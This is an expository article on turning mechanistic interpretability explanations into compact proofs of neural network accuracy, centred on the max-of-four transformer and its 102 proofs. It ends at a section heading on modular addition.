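# Scaling rigorous mechanistic explanations from toy networks to frontier models

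## What counts as a rigorous explanation of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as its behavior, and most of their explanations are partial. For a few very small networks, such as ones that pick the largest of four numbers or combine two shuffles of five objects, they have explanations complete enough to prove mathematically how often the network answers correctly. No such explanation exists for anything like the language models in commercial use, and researchers do not know whether anyone can produce one or what would be an acceptable substitute.

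### One small transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called its *weights* or *parameters*. Training changes them a little at a time until the outputs on a set of examples are mostly right, and after that they stay fixed. A convenient running example is the network that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so for 5, 17, 42, 9 the right answer is 42. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in close to its simplest form.

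The computation starts from two tables. The first, the embedding, has a row of 32 numbers for each of the 64 possible inputs, or *tokens*. The second has a row of the same length for each of the four positions. The network adds each token's row to the row for its position, which gives every position a list of 32 numbers called the *residual stream*. Later parts of the network take this list as input and add their results to it. Numbers like these, which change with the input, are called *activations*.

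Next comes *attention*, the step that moves information between positions. Two weight matrices, Q and K, produce a score for each of the four positions as seen from the last one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. Two more matrices, V and O, transform the list at each position, and the network adds the average of the results, weighted by those fractions, to the residual stream at the last position. A final matrix, U, converts the 32 numbers there into 64 *logits*, one score per possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the output. With x for the input and E and P for the two tables:

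```
h0 = xE + P
h1 = h0 + softmax(h0 Q Kᵀ h0ᵀ / √32) h0 V O
logits = (last row of h1) U
```

The entire network has 8,320 weights. Its *accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the right answer has the highest logit. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points and measured an average accuracy of 99.92% over all possible inputs.

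A processing stage of this kind is a *layer*, and a large language model stacks many of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) explains that each block of a modern language model pairs attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately and also adds its output to the residual stream. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The units in the middle are its *neurons*. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. ReLU makes explanation much harder because a chain of matrix multiplications can be merged into one, but not when there is a ReLU between them. The max-of-four network has no MLP, which is part of what makes it tractable.

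### Circuits and ablation

A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's weights compute its outputs, usually in terms of *circuits*, which are groups of weights that together perform one identifiable part of the computation. Gross and colleagues found two important circuits in the max-of-four network. One sets the attention, giving each number, on average, about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it. The other copies the number that has the attention to the output by raising its logit. If the input is 5, 17, 42, 9, nearly all of the attention goes to 42, so the network outputs 42.

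To find out whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it. They overwrite its activations with zeros or an average and measure how performance changes. In the max-of-four network, part of the attention score depends on a number's position in the sequence, not its value. When Gross and colleagues set that part to zero, average accuracy moved from 99.92% to 99.93%, so position plays almost no role in how the network finds the maximum.

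### Why tests are not enough

The explanation also suggests which inputs the network might get wrong, such as 41, 41, 41, 42. At a ratio of 3.4 to one, the single 42 gets only about 53% of the attention, and the three 41s share the other 47%. The network may still give the right answer, but the margin is thin. Only 252 inputs, roughly one in 67,000, consist of three copies of a number and one of its successor, so a test on 10,000 random inputs has an 86% chance of containing none of them.

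A sound argument from a network's mechanism would cover untested inputs, because it starts from the weights, which are the same for every input. This hardly matters for a toy network, where anyone can run all the inputs, but it is the main reason to want a proof for a large one. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, host Daniel Filan described the concern as a hard-to-find subset of inputs on which a system behaves very badly. Good results on a random sample show that such inputs are rare under the process that drew the sample, but not that there are none, and they are weak evidence if later inputs come from a different process. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, similarly describes reasoning from a model's structure as deductive and sampling as an inductive leap from individual examples.

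On the AXRP podcast, Gross gave a second reason for using proofs. If AI systems are to write explanations of other AI systems, someone has to grade those explanations, and plausible labels on neurons are hard to grade. A proof is harder to fake, and its length and the strength of its conclusion both measure how much understanding went into it.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about mechanisms varies widely in strength. The weakest is an illustrative circuit, where a researcher runs some examples, notes which parts of the network are active, and describes what they appear to do. For large language models, researchers often describe a second network instead, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, which they train to reproduce the model's activations with only a few units active at a time. They label each unit according to the inputs that activate it.

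Ladner and Althoff checked how stable those labels are by replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym and comparing the twenty most active units before and after. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, where 1 means the same twenty units and 0 means none in common. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05. In one example, labels about cultivating a pathogen were replaced by labels about workplace culture. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the stand-in, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps. Either way, an illustrative circuit can miss what happens on inputs nobody examined.

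A causal test ablates or alters the part of a network thought to produce a behavior and checks whether the behavior stops. The test can miss a different mechanism that would have reacted in the same way. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Stander and colleagues had argued that such networks rely on sorting the 120 possible shuffles into equal-sized blocks, called cosets. Their interventions fitted this account. For instance, flipping the sign of one input's embedding destroyed the network's accuracy, while flipping both left it intact.

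Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, those numbers cannot be usefully split into cosets, so the networks cannot be using the proposed method. The results still appeared to support it, with 0% accuracy after one flip and 99.69% after both. Passing a causal test may therefore be only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing one can rule it out.

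When a network has few possible inputs, running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy and is logically as good as any proof. But an exhaustive check can miss the mechanism. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier explanations of networks that do modular addition had left the MLP as a black box. In one case, researchers had learned what the layer does by recording its output for every possible input, which for addition modulo 59 means 3,481 pairs of numbers. The resulting description is accurate, but it compresses nothing and doesn't explain how the layer produces those outputs.

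Exhaustive checks also quickly become impossible. Gross told AXRP that an exhaustive check of the max-of-four network takes a minute or a minute and a half, and that each additional token multiplies the work by the vocabulary size, here 64. At that rate, five numbers would take more than an hour, six would take three or four days, and ten would take over 100,000 years.

A good enough explanation of a network's mechanism lets one prove a guarantee about all the inputs with far less computation than running the network on each of them. Gross and colleagues call this a compact proof. The guarantee covers only what the theorem states. A proof of 95% average accuracy, for example, does not identify the other 5%, so the average is the wrong thing to bound if a handful of failures would be catastrophic. Filan raised this problem with Gross on AXRP. Gross replied that the proofs split the inputs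 into cases and bound the worst result in each, so the same method can give dangerous cases more weight, though the bounds might become much worse.

The lack of a good proof does not refute an explanation, either. Wu and colleagues treat a strong guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation but a weak guarantee as only weak evidence against it, since the problem may be in how someone turned the explanation into a proof.

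### Lower bounds, including worthless ones

Guarantees about accuracy usually take the form of a *lower bound*, a number that the true accuracy cannot fall below. If we run the max-of-four network on half of its inputs and every answer is right, its accuracy is at least 50%, even if the other answers are all wrong. If we don't run it at all, we can still guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%. This is a *vacuous bound*, which is useless because it holds for every network.

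Even a serious attempt to prove a bound on a network's accuracy can produce a vacuous one, such as a guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%. This happens because no explanation matches a trained network exactly, and a proof has to account for the parts the explanation leaves out. It does so by *pessimal ablation*, which sets those parts to whatever values would hurt performance most, rather than to zero or their average as an ordinary ablation would.

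Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 3 logits ahead of its closest rival. If the unexplained part can reduce that lead by at most 2, the network's answer is certainly right. But if the best provable bound on the reduction is 5, the proof can't show that the answer is right, though the actual reduction may be 0.1. If this happens on every input, the proof guarantees only 0% accuracy for a network that may be nearly perfect.

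### The distance in size

Researchers have derived performance figures or error bounds from the weights only for tiny networks. The parameter counts below follow from the dimensions each team gives for its network.

| Task | Parameters | Result derived from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the smaller of two numbers (ARC) | 10 | An error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one |
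| Largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 | Lower bounds on accuracy |
| Combining shuffles of five objects (Wu and colleagues) | About 79,000 | Lower bounds on accuracy, vacuous for about half of the trained networks |
| Addition modulo 59 (Yip and colleagues) | About 212,000 | A bound on the error in an explanation of the MLP, not on overall accuracy |

Parameter counts are a little arbitrary for networks this small. The shuffle network shrinks to 46,200 parameters if its adjacent matrices are multiplied together, and some of the addition network's weights do nothing because its attention is constant. These differences matter little in a comparison with a frontier model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts that Chinese model at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 35 million times the size of the shuffle network. Only about 104 billion of them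 are active in any one computation, but that is still more than a million times the shuffle network's size.

The number of possible inputs grows even faster than the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts around a million tokens at once. If its vocabulary had only 64 tokens, like the max-of-four network's, the number of possible inputs of that length would have about 1.8 million digits.

Narrower guarantees exist for language models. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much a stand-in for an individual layer of GPT-2 can differ from that layer on small variations of a given sentence, but they report that the verification software does not yet scale to the full model. Size is not the only obstacle, because even a network with 432 parameters remains unexplained under ARC's demanding standard of full understanding.

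## How an explanation becomes a proof about a network

The accuracy guarantees for the max-of-four and shuffle networks are theorems of the same form. Gross and colleagues write it like this:

```
E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b,   with (l, t) drawn from D
```

M is the network, t is an input, and l is the correct answer for t. D is the *input distribution*, which gives the probability of each input. The function f scores a single output, and E is the average over D. In words, the network's average score on D is at least b.

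For the max-of-four network, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the average score is the accuracy. f can also be a different score. If that score should be small, as a loss should, the theorem has to be an upper bound, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the argument is otherwise the same.

### The computation and the argument

A proof of such a theorem has two parts. The first is a computation, C, which takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is an argument, Q, that for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running C on the trained network then gives b. Gross told AXRP that in practice C is a function written in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and Q is a pen-and-paper argument. Both could be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks every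 step of a proof.

The mechanistic explanation guides the choice of C. Most earlier verification methods use only a network's architecture, whereas here the researcher has studied the trained weights and knows which parts of the calculation matter. If the explanation is wrong, the theorem is still true, because Q holds for all weights. But C will return a low bound for a network that works differently from the explanation, so the bound can be used to grade the explanation.

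The full proof would consist of Q and a record of every step C takes on the weights. The record would make up almost all of the proof's length, since even a list of the weights is much longer than any reasonable Q. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the amount of computation needed to run C. They count the individual arithmetic operations and work out how fast the computation grows with the size of the network and its input.

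A proof's length includes only the computation needed to check it, so Gross and colleagues might spend weeks studying a network without adding to the length. Similarly, when C needs to split a matrix into simpler factors, they count only the computation needed to verify that the factors are valid and multiply back to the original. A compact proof can therefore take a lot of work to find. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the key bottleneck in scaling the approach.

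### A network with sixteen inputs

As an example, an invented network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 3 and should output the larger. It has 16 possible inputs and produces four logits, one for each possible answer. In a brute-force proof, C runs the network on all 16 inputs and returns the share it gets right. Q is then trivial, because that share is the accuracy by definition.

For a shorter proof, suppose we can rewrite the network's calculation exactly as a sum of three tables, each with four rows of four logits. The network looks up the larger number in table 1, the first number in table 2 and the second number in table 3, and adds the three rows. (Real networks are never this tidy.) Our explanation is that table 1 does the work. Tables 2 and 3 together make up the *residual term*, the difference between what the network computes and what the explanation says it computes. C could then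 be:

```
lead  = smallest lead of the right answer in table 1
harm  = largest cut in a lead from table 2
        + largest cut in a lead from table 3
bound = 100% if lead > harm, otherwise 0%
```

Q is only slightly harder than before. On every input, the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer by at least the lead minus the harm. If that difference is positive, the network is right on all 16 inputs. Otherwise, C returns the vacuous bound of 0%.

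Suppose the right answer always leads by at least 2 in table 1, and tables 2 and 3 can each reduce that lead by at most 0.25. Together they can reduce it by at most 0.5, so the right answer always wins by at least 1.5, and we have proved 100% accuracy. But if we can only show that they reduce it by at most 2.5, the guaranteed lead is −0.5, and the same method proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, even if the network never makes a mistake.

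With such small numbers the proof saves almost no work, since C reads 12 rows instead of running the network on 16 inputs. If the numbers went up to 63, C would read 192 rows instead of running the network on 4,096 inputs. The saving grows with the range of numbers, because the number of rows is proportional to the range and the number of inputs is proportional to its square.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

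The second line of C is a pessimal ablation. It uses the most damaging values in tables 2 and 3, without working out what they contribute on any particular input.

C can do this with little computation because it can include inputs that don't exist. Suppose the larger number is 1. The most damaging row of table 2 might be the one for 3. C will then use that row, even though the first number can't be 3 if the larger one is 1. Gross and colleagues call such an imaginary case a *relaxed input*. For the proof to work, every real input must have a relaxed counterpart on which the score is no better. If the network does well enough on all the relaxed inputs, it must also do well enough on the real ones.

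The relaxed inputs can be much easier to handle, even though there are more of them. Gross and colleagues choose them so that a few extreme cases are provably the worst, and C only has to check those. They call this a convex relaxation, by analogy with optimization problems in which a point that is worse than all its neighbors is the worst point overall.

A relaxation can easily be too loose. The attention step in the max-of-four network takes a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst member. Using this fact takes very little computation, but Gross and colleagues point out that it leads to a bound of 0%, because it allows all the attention to go to a wrong number, and the network would then fail. A useful relaxation has to rule out at least some of the attention patterns that can't occur.

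We can often recover part of a lost bound by splitting the inputs into cases. Suppose in table 1 the right answer leads by 3 when the larger number is 3, and by 2 otherwise. A harm of 2.5 is then too small to change the answer on the seven inputs that contain a 3. If C handles each possible larger number separately, it can guarantee seven right answers out of 16, or about 44%. The computation takes slightly longer.

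### Length against tightness

Proofs range from the empty proof, which Gross and colleagues call the null proof, to the brute-force proof. The null proof requires no computation but gives a vacuous bound, while brute force requires the most computation and gives an exact one. Gross and colleagues measure the *tightness* of a bound by dividing it by the true score, so the null proof has a tightness of 0 and brute force has a tightness of 1.

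Running the network on only some of the inputs gives a bound between the two and requires no understanding of the network. Gross noted on AXRP that we can choose inputs the network gets right, so the bound rises linearly with proof length until it reaches the true accuracy. By this measure, an explanation is useful only if it gives a better bound than this method does for the same proof length. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the method, Gross described the goal as finding either the shortest proof of a given bound or the best bound for a given proof length.

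The two aims conflict because a shorter computation has to ignore more of the detail in the weights, and the proof must assume the worst about whatever it ignores. In the max-of-four network, for instance, one of the longer proofs gives a bound of about 95%, while some of the shortest give around 30%. A more accurate explanation can ease the conflict by reducing how much the proof has to assume the worst about.

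A good explanation shortens the computation needed to establish the bound, which is different from giving a short description of the network. If a network always finds the maximum, "it computes the maximum" is a short and perfect description of its behavior, but it doesn't help prove that these particular weights do so. Gross said on AXRP that an explanation can also be bigger than the network and still give a short proof, provided that only a small part of it is needed for each input.

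### Random values instead of the worst ones

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced a milder test than assuming the worst about the unexplained parts of a network. A researcher first writes down which parts of the network compute which quantities, and which parts don't matter. An algorithm then makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. It replaces an activation that supposedly doesn't matter with the same part's activation on another random input. If an activation supposedly represents some quantity, the replacement comes from a random input on which that quantity has the same value. It makes all these swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

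Redwood Research prefers random replacements to zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never encounters in normal use. It also considered enormous values, which would break almost any network. But that would only refute the claim that an activation is literally unused, which hardly anyone makes. People usually claim that the activation carries no information relevant to the task. Pessimal ablation is less extreme than inserting arbitrarily large values, because it starts from the values the unexplained part can take on possible inputs, although a loose relaxation may allow worse values.

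The two tests can give very different results on the 16-input network. Suppose the harm of 2.5 comes from one bad row in table 2 and one in table 3, each of which can cut a lead by 1.25, while the other rows are harmless. Causal scrubbing would draw both bad rows together only one time in 16, so the scrubbed network would be right at least 94% of the time. The simple proof would still guarantee only 0% accuracy. The scrubbing result is closer to the truth, because the real network can be wrong only on the one input that uses both bad rows.

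However, an explanation can score well on causal scrubbing and still be incomplete. Redwood Research describe a network that uses a rule of thumb along with other circuits that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those circuits only reduce performance. An explanation that leaves them out can therefore seem to account for all of the network's performance when it doesn't. Redwood Research regard explanations of networks as always open to being overturned by a later argument, unlike valid proofs.

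Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. On a scale from 0% (the network's performance if the correct answers were shuffled) to 100% (its original performance), an explanation of how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance scored 72%. An explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a pattern from earlier in a text scored 35% at first and 86% after Redwood Research added more pathways. A few months later, a member of the team wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A lower bound of 35% might be disappointing, but it would clearly mean that the network performs at least that well.

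Causal scrubbing also doesn't penalize long explanations. Gross pointed out on AXRP that the whole network would pass perfectly as an explanation of itself. As a proof, that explanation amounts to brute force, which is exact but as long as possible. He still thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, with the amount of computation added to the score.

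### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee applies to the distribution D and may be much weaker for another one. In the version of the 16-input proof that splits the inputs into cases, the 44% depends on all inputs being equally likely. If inputs containing a 3 made up only 1% of those the network receives, the guarantee would drop to 1%. Reweighting the cases requires no new proof, but Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor if the new distribution favors inputs that the proof handled with little computation. The theorem gives no guarantee for inputs outside the original set, such as a list of five numbers given to a network built for four.

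The score f also has to be a precise formula. Such a formula is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for whether a language model's answer is safe. Gross suggested on AXRP proving something about a crude substitute, for example that a second model always outputs "no" when asked whether an output is dangerous. To cover rare inputs, D could include every possible sequence up to some length. The theorem would be about the second model's answers, which could be wrong. Gross hopes that a short enough proof would show why the outputs look safe, so that people could judge whether they are. Nobody has tried this on a large model.

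Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, both when they run the network and when they run C. If rounding changes the value of C by less than ε and the network's average score by less than ε′, the guarantee for the network as it runs on a computer is b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to supply ε and ε′, but they left that to future work. Rounding is very unlikely to matter when the right answer's logit is 1.5 above the next highest, but it could change the answer when two logits are almost tied.

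## The max-of-K transformer and its 102 proofs

Gross and colleagues wrote and compared 102 proofs about the max-of-four network to find out whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could run every case and so compare each bound with the true accuracy. They trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, which took under an hour of processor time. The 151 networks work in much the same way, so one explanation covers all of them.

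### Three paths to the output

The network has one attention head, meaning one set of the matrices Q, K, V and O, and softmax is its only nonlinear step. We can therefore multiply out the matrices on either side of the softmax in advance. Leaving position aside, this gives three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

```
attention table = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ   how strongly the last number attends to each number
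copying table   = E V O U     what each attended number adds to the 64 logits
direct table    = E U         what the last number adds to the logits by itself
```

On the input 5, 17, 42, 9, the network takes the entries for 5, 17, 42 and 9 from row 9 of the attention table. Scaling and softmax turn these entries into weights for averaging rows 5, 17, 42 and 9 of the copying table. The network then adds row 9 of the direct table and outputs the number with the highest total. Two much smaller tables hold the effects of position on attention and on copying. Researchers usually call the attention part the QK circuit and the copying part the OV circuit.

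### Evidence for the mechanism

To check that attention favors large numbers, Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits any table into a sum of simpler *rank-one* tables. Each entry in a rank-one table is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 128 numbers describe all 4,096 entries. The decomposition also gives each rank-one table a size, called its singular value. For the attention table, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, so a single rank-one table accounts for nearly all of it.

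The row numbers in that rank-one table are almost all equal, so the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number. The column numbers rise with the size of the number, and each step up by one adds about 1.24 to the score. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as the number one below it.

In the copying table, each number should raise its own logit the most. On average, a number's own logit is 21.7 above the others in its row, and it is the highest in the row for every number above about 6. Copying fails for the smallest few numbers, but this hardly affects accuracy because only one input in 7,000 has only numbers below 7.

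The entries in the direct table are small, around 2.5, and position matters even less. The entries slightly favor large answers, which is a sensible default because the largest of four random numbers is usually large.

All of this is measurement, and none of it yet guarantees any level of accuracy.

### From every input to pure sequences

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations.

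Gross told AXRP that he looked for shorter proofs by first setting a limit on computation. For example, he might let the computation grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, then look for the most informative way to split the inputs into that many cases. A cubic limit allows roughly one case for each combination of three numbers, and he split the inputs by the largest number, the last number and one other.

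An input can contain four different numbers, but a theorem about softmax lets the proof ignore the fourth. For the earlier example 5, 17, 42, 9, the *pure sequences* are 5, 5, 42, 9 and 17, 17, 42, 9, where a single number fills both spare positions. The theorem implies that if the network is right on both pure sequences, however we order their first three numbers, it is also right on the original.

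Either the 17 or the 5 could be harder for the network. The 17 draws more attention away from the 42, but the 5 might raise a wrong logit more per unit of attention. The theorem shows that, whichever is harder, the two possible changes have opposite effects for any given wrong answer. If turning the 17 into a 5 lowers that answer's score relative to the right one, then turning the 5 into a 17 raises it. So at least one of the pure sequences must be as bad as the original or worse.

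This avoids the useless 0% bound that comes from letting all the attention go to a wrong number. Pure sequences are real inputs, so the proof uses attention patterns that the network actually produces, apart from some worst-case assumptions about position.

For example, suppose the largest number is 42, the last is 9, and two smaller numbers fill the spare positions. C tests each number from 0 to 41 by putting it in both spare positions, in the least favorable order. If all 42 numbers pass, the network is right on all 3 × 42² = 5,292 inputs of this kind, since the 42 can be in any of the first three places. If only 41 fails, the proof leaves out the 249 inputs that contain a 41, even if the network gets most of them right, and guarantees only the other 3 × 41² = 5,043.

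There are about 179,000 such tests, compared with 16.8 million inputs, and C can store and reuse most of the intermediate results. The cubic proof therefore takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the 151 networks.

This proof uses very little of the explanation. According to Gross on AXRP, it requires only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, with everything else treated as error. That is enough to make the required computation grow with the square of the input length rather than exponentially.

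Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to check this, most of them on longer inputs and some with a vocabulary of 128. With the original vocabulary, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations for twenty numbers, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. These results are more impressive than the ones for four numbers, because nobody can check every input of length twenty, and without a proof the accuracy can only be estimated by sampling.

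### Below cubic

For a proof to grow more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size, C can't go through every combination of three numbers. It has to work with two at a time, and the fact that attention rises with a number's size starts to matter.

If all the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the right answer usually leads by at least 7 logits when the largest number has all the attention. A number just below the largest could add at most about 13 logits to a wrong answer. A number three below could add at most 1.1, and a number four below at most 0.3.

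C therefore uses a gap, such as 3, and treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as one number. It assumes that this number has the worst effect on the logits and draws the most attention of any in the group, even if those two properties belong to different numbers. C counts inputs with a number inside the gap as wrong. The search for the best gap in each case doesn't count toward the proof's length. Most of the gaps are between 1 and 5, and they exclude about 6.9% of inputs.

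Working with two numbers at a time causes another loss. Suppose C has to find the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't try every combination of x, y and z. It could add the lowest f to the lowest g, but these may occur at different values of y. In an invented example, f is 10 when y is 0 and −10 when y is 1, while g is −10 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1, plus or minus 0.1 depending on z. The sum never falls below −0.1, but adding the two minimums gives −20.1.

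The *mean-plus-difference trick* avoids this by first averaging g over z. C adds that average to f, using the same y for both, and the tens cancel. Only the variation of 0.1 is left to handle separately, so the bound is −0.1, which is exact. The trick works when one of the quantities barely changes along one direction, and researchers can use the mechanistic explanation to predict where that will happen. In the max-of-four network, for instance, attention barely depends on the last number. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% without the trick and 70.2% with it, and takes about 2²¹ operations either way.

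### Cheaper still

The sub-cubic proof multiplies out all three large tables. Gross and colleagues also tried to avoid this, starting with the attention table. They compute its rank-one part exactly, which is cheap, and then look for a bound on the residual term that doesn't require working it out. Only differences within a row matter here, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention unchanged. For a product of two matrices A and B, the *max-row-difference trick* bounds these differences as follows:

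```
largest difference in row r of AB
    ≤ sum over k of |A[r,k]| × (largest difference in row k of B)
```

If a row of A is (2, −1) and the rows of B are (3, 1) and (5, 4), the product is (1, −2), whose entries differ by 3. The trick gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which is too high because it ignores the minus sign that makes the two contributions partly cancel. But C has to find the largest difference in each row of B only once and can reuse it for every row of A.

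With rank-one attention and this trick, the average bound is 67.5%. If C instead bounds the residual term using only its largest singular value, the bound drops to 28.4%. Treating the direct table in a similar way gives 63.3% with the trick and 0.0003% without it, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These inputs presumably repeat one number four times, so it doesn't matter where the attention goes. There are 64 such inputs, and copying fails for about seven of the numbers.

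The proofs that need the least compute bound the error from each matrix separately, without multiplying out any part of the attention calculation. Their guarantees fall to around 30% because the worst-case errors compound.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
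| Sub-cubic, no mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Rank-one attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Rank-one attention, singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified direct path, singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |
| Attention and direct path, each matrix bounded separately | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

Apart from brute force and the cubic proof, the 102 proofs are variations on the sub-cubic one. Each variation uses one of ten ways of bounding the error in attention and one of five ways of handling the direct path, with or without the mean-plus-difference trick.

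The proofs in the lower rows of the table would scale better to a larger network, but in this one their operation counts are barely different and can even be higher. With a vocabulary of 64 and a width of 32, avoiding a matrix multiplication saves very few operations, and verifying the singular value decomposition adds some.

The brute-force figure deserves some caution too, because it amounts to 8 million operations per input, which seems like a lot for a network with 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues revised their paper repeatedly between June and December 2024, and the figures here are from the last revision. When they first announced the results, they put brute force at 2⁴⁰ operations and the cubic proof's bound at 98.5%. Even by that lower estimate, the cubic proof needs about 33,000 times fewer operations than brute force.

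### The part that would not compress

Every proof shorter than brute force multiplies out the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to get a useful bound on it with less computation, although copying is the easier half of the mechanism to describe.

The attention table is easy to compress because almost everything in it depends on the size of a number. The copying table is harder to compress because each of the 64 numbers has to raise its own logit above the other 63, which a rank-one table can't do. A perfect copying table, with the same positive value all along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, would have rank 64. The network's table has rank at most 32, because everything passes through lists of 32 numbers, yet it copies nearly all the numbers correctly. Gross and colleagues attributed their failure to shorten this part of the proof partly to not understanding how the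 network does this. They suspected that they would need a more elaborate algorithm, which they had not finished.

"It copies the number" therefore accurately describes the circuit but does not yet explain it well enough for a proof. The proofs instead check the table entry by entry, which amounts to brute force on one part of the network.

### Length, understanding and tightness

To compare how much understanding goes into each proof, Gross and colleagues count its *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior if the proof's assumptions about its structure were exactly right. Brute force assumes nothing, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into separate paths, which leaves 12,800 numbers, the entries of the three large tables and the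 two small ones for position. Assuming that the attention table has rank one would replace 4,096 of those with 128.

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that shortening a proof requires understanding. The copying circuit fits this pattern, since the part they couldn't shorten is also the part they couldn't explain. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. The sub-cubic proofs in the table are too close together to show a trend among themselves, with 2¹² or 2¹³ unexplained dimensions and 2²¹ or 2²² operations.

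Some correlation was also inevitable, because the researchers shortened the proofs using structure they already knew about. The evidence would be more convincing if an automated search for short proofs found none that worked without capturing something about the mechanism.

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs can also provide understanding. For example, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changes the bound, which shows that the direct path doesn't depend much on the last number. They acknowledge, though, that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

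The second finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The attention table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 networks than in others, and a proof that treats it as rank one describes those networks better. For proofs of the same length, the bounds are higher in networks where the first singular value is larger relative to the second. This ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bounds for the type of proof with the clearest trend, and for 22% to 42% in the networks with longer inputs.

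This is better evidence than the comparison of proof lengths, because the proof stays the same and only the network changes. But the trend partly follows from how the proofs are constructed. The type of proof with the clearest trend uses the largest singular value of the residual term as its error bound, so a network with a larger residual necessarily does worse. The result still shows that the bound responds to errors in the explanation that hardly show up in accuracy, since nearly all of these networks are almost perfect at the task.

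Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give worse bounds, which seems to conflict with the two findings. Gross and colleagues presented this as a puzzle in their NeurIPS 2024 slides. They attribute it to people using the extra understanding to shorten proofs, which loosens the bounds. Among proofs of similar length, better understanding still gives better bounds. For example, the mean-plus-difference trick doubles the sub-cubic bound with almost no extra computation.

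All 755 networks have the same simple architecture and do the same kind of task, which suits the method well. The answer is always one of the inputs, and the theorem about pure sequences applies to tasks where a network picks out one element and copies it. There is no comparable theorem for most of what a language model does. The techniques for bounding errors seem more general. Gross told AXRP that he had worried they might be specific to max-of-K, but they worked in exactly the same way for modular addition and for combining shuffles. ARC, which supported the project, considers it a useful starting point but thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

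On AXRP, Filan asked why it matters whether a proof multiplies out the matrices, since that takes far less compute than running a large network on every input. Gross agreed that it would be feasible even in a large network. He said the difficulty comes from nonlinear functions between the matrices, such as the ReLU in an MLP, because a proof then has to account for all the ways they might interact.

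## Modular addition and the problem of compressing an MLP layer

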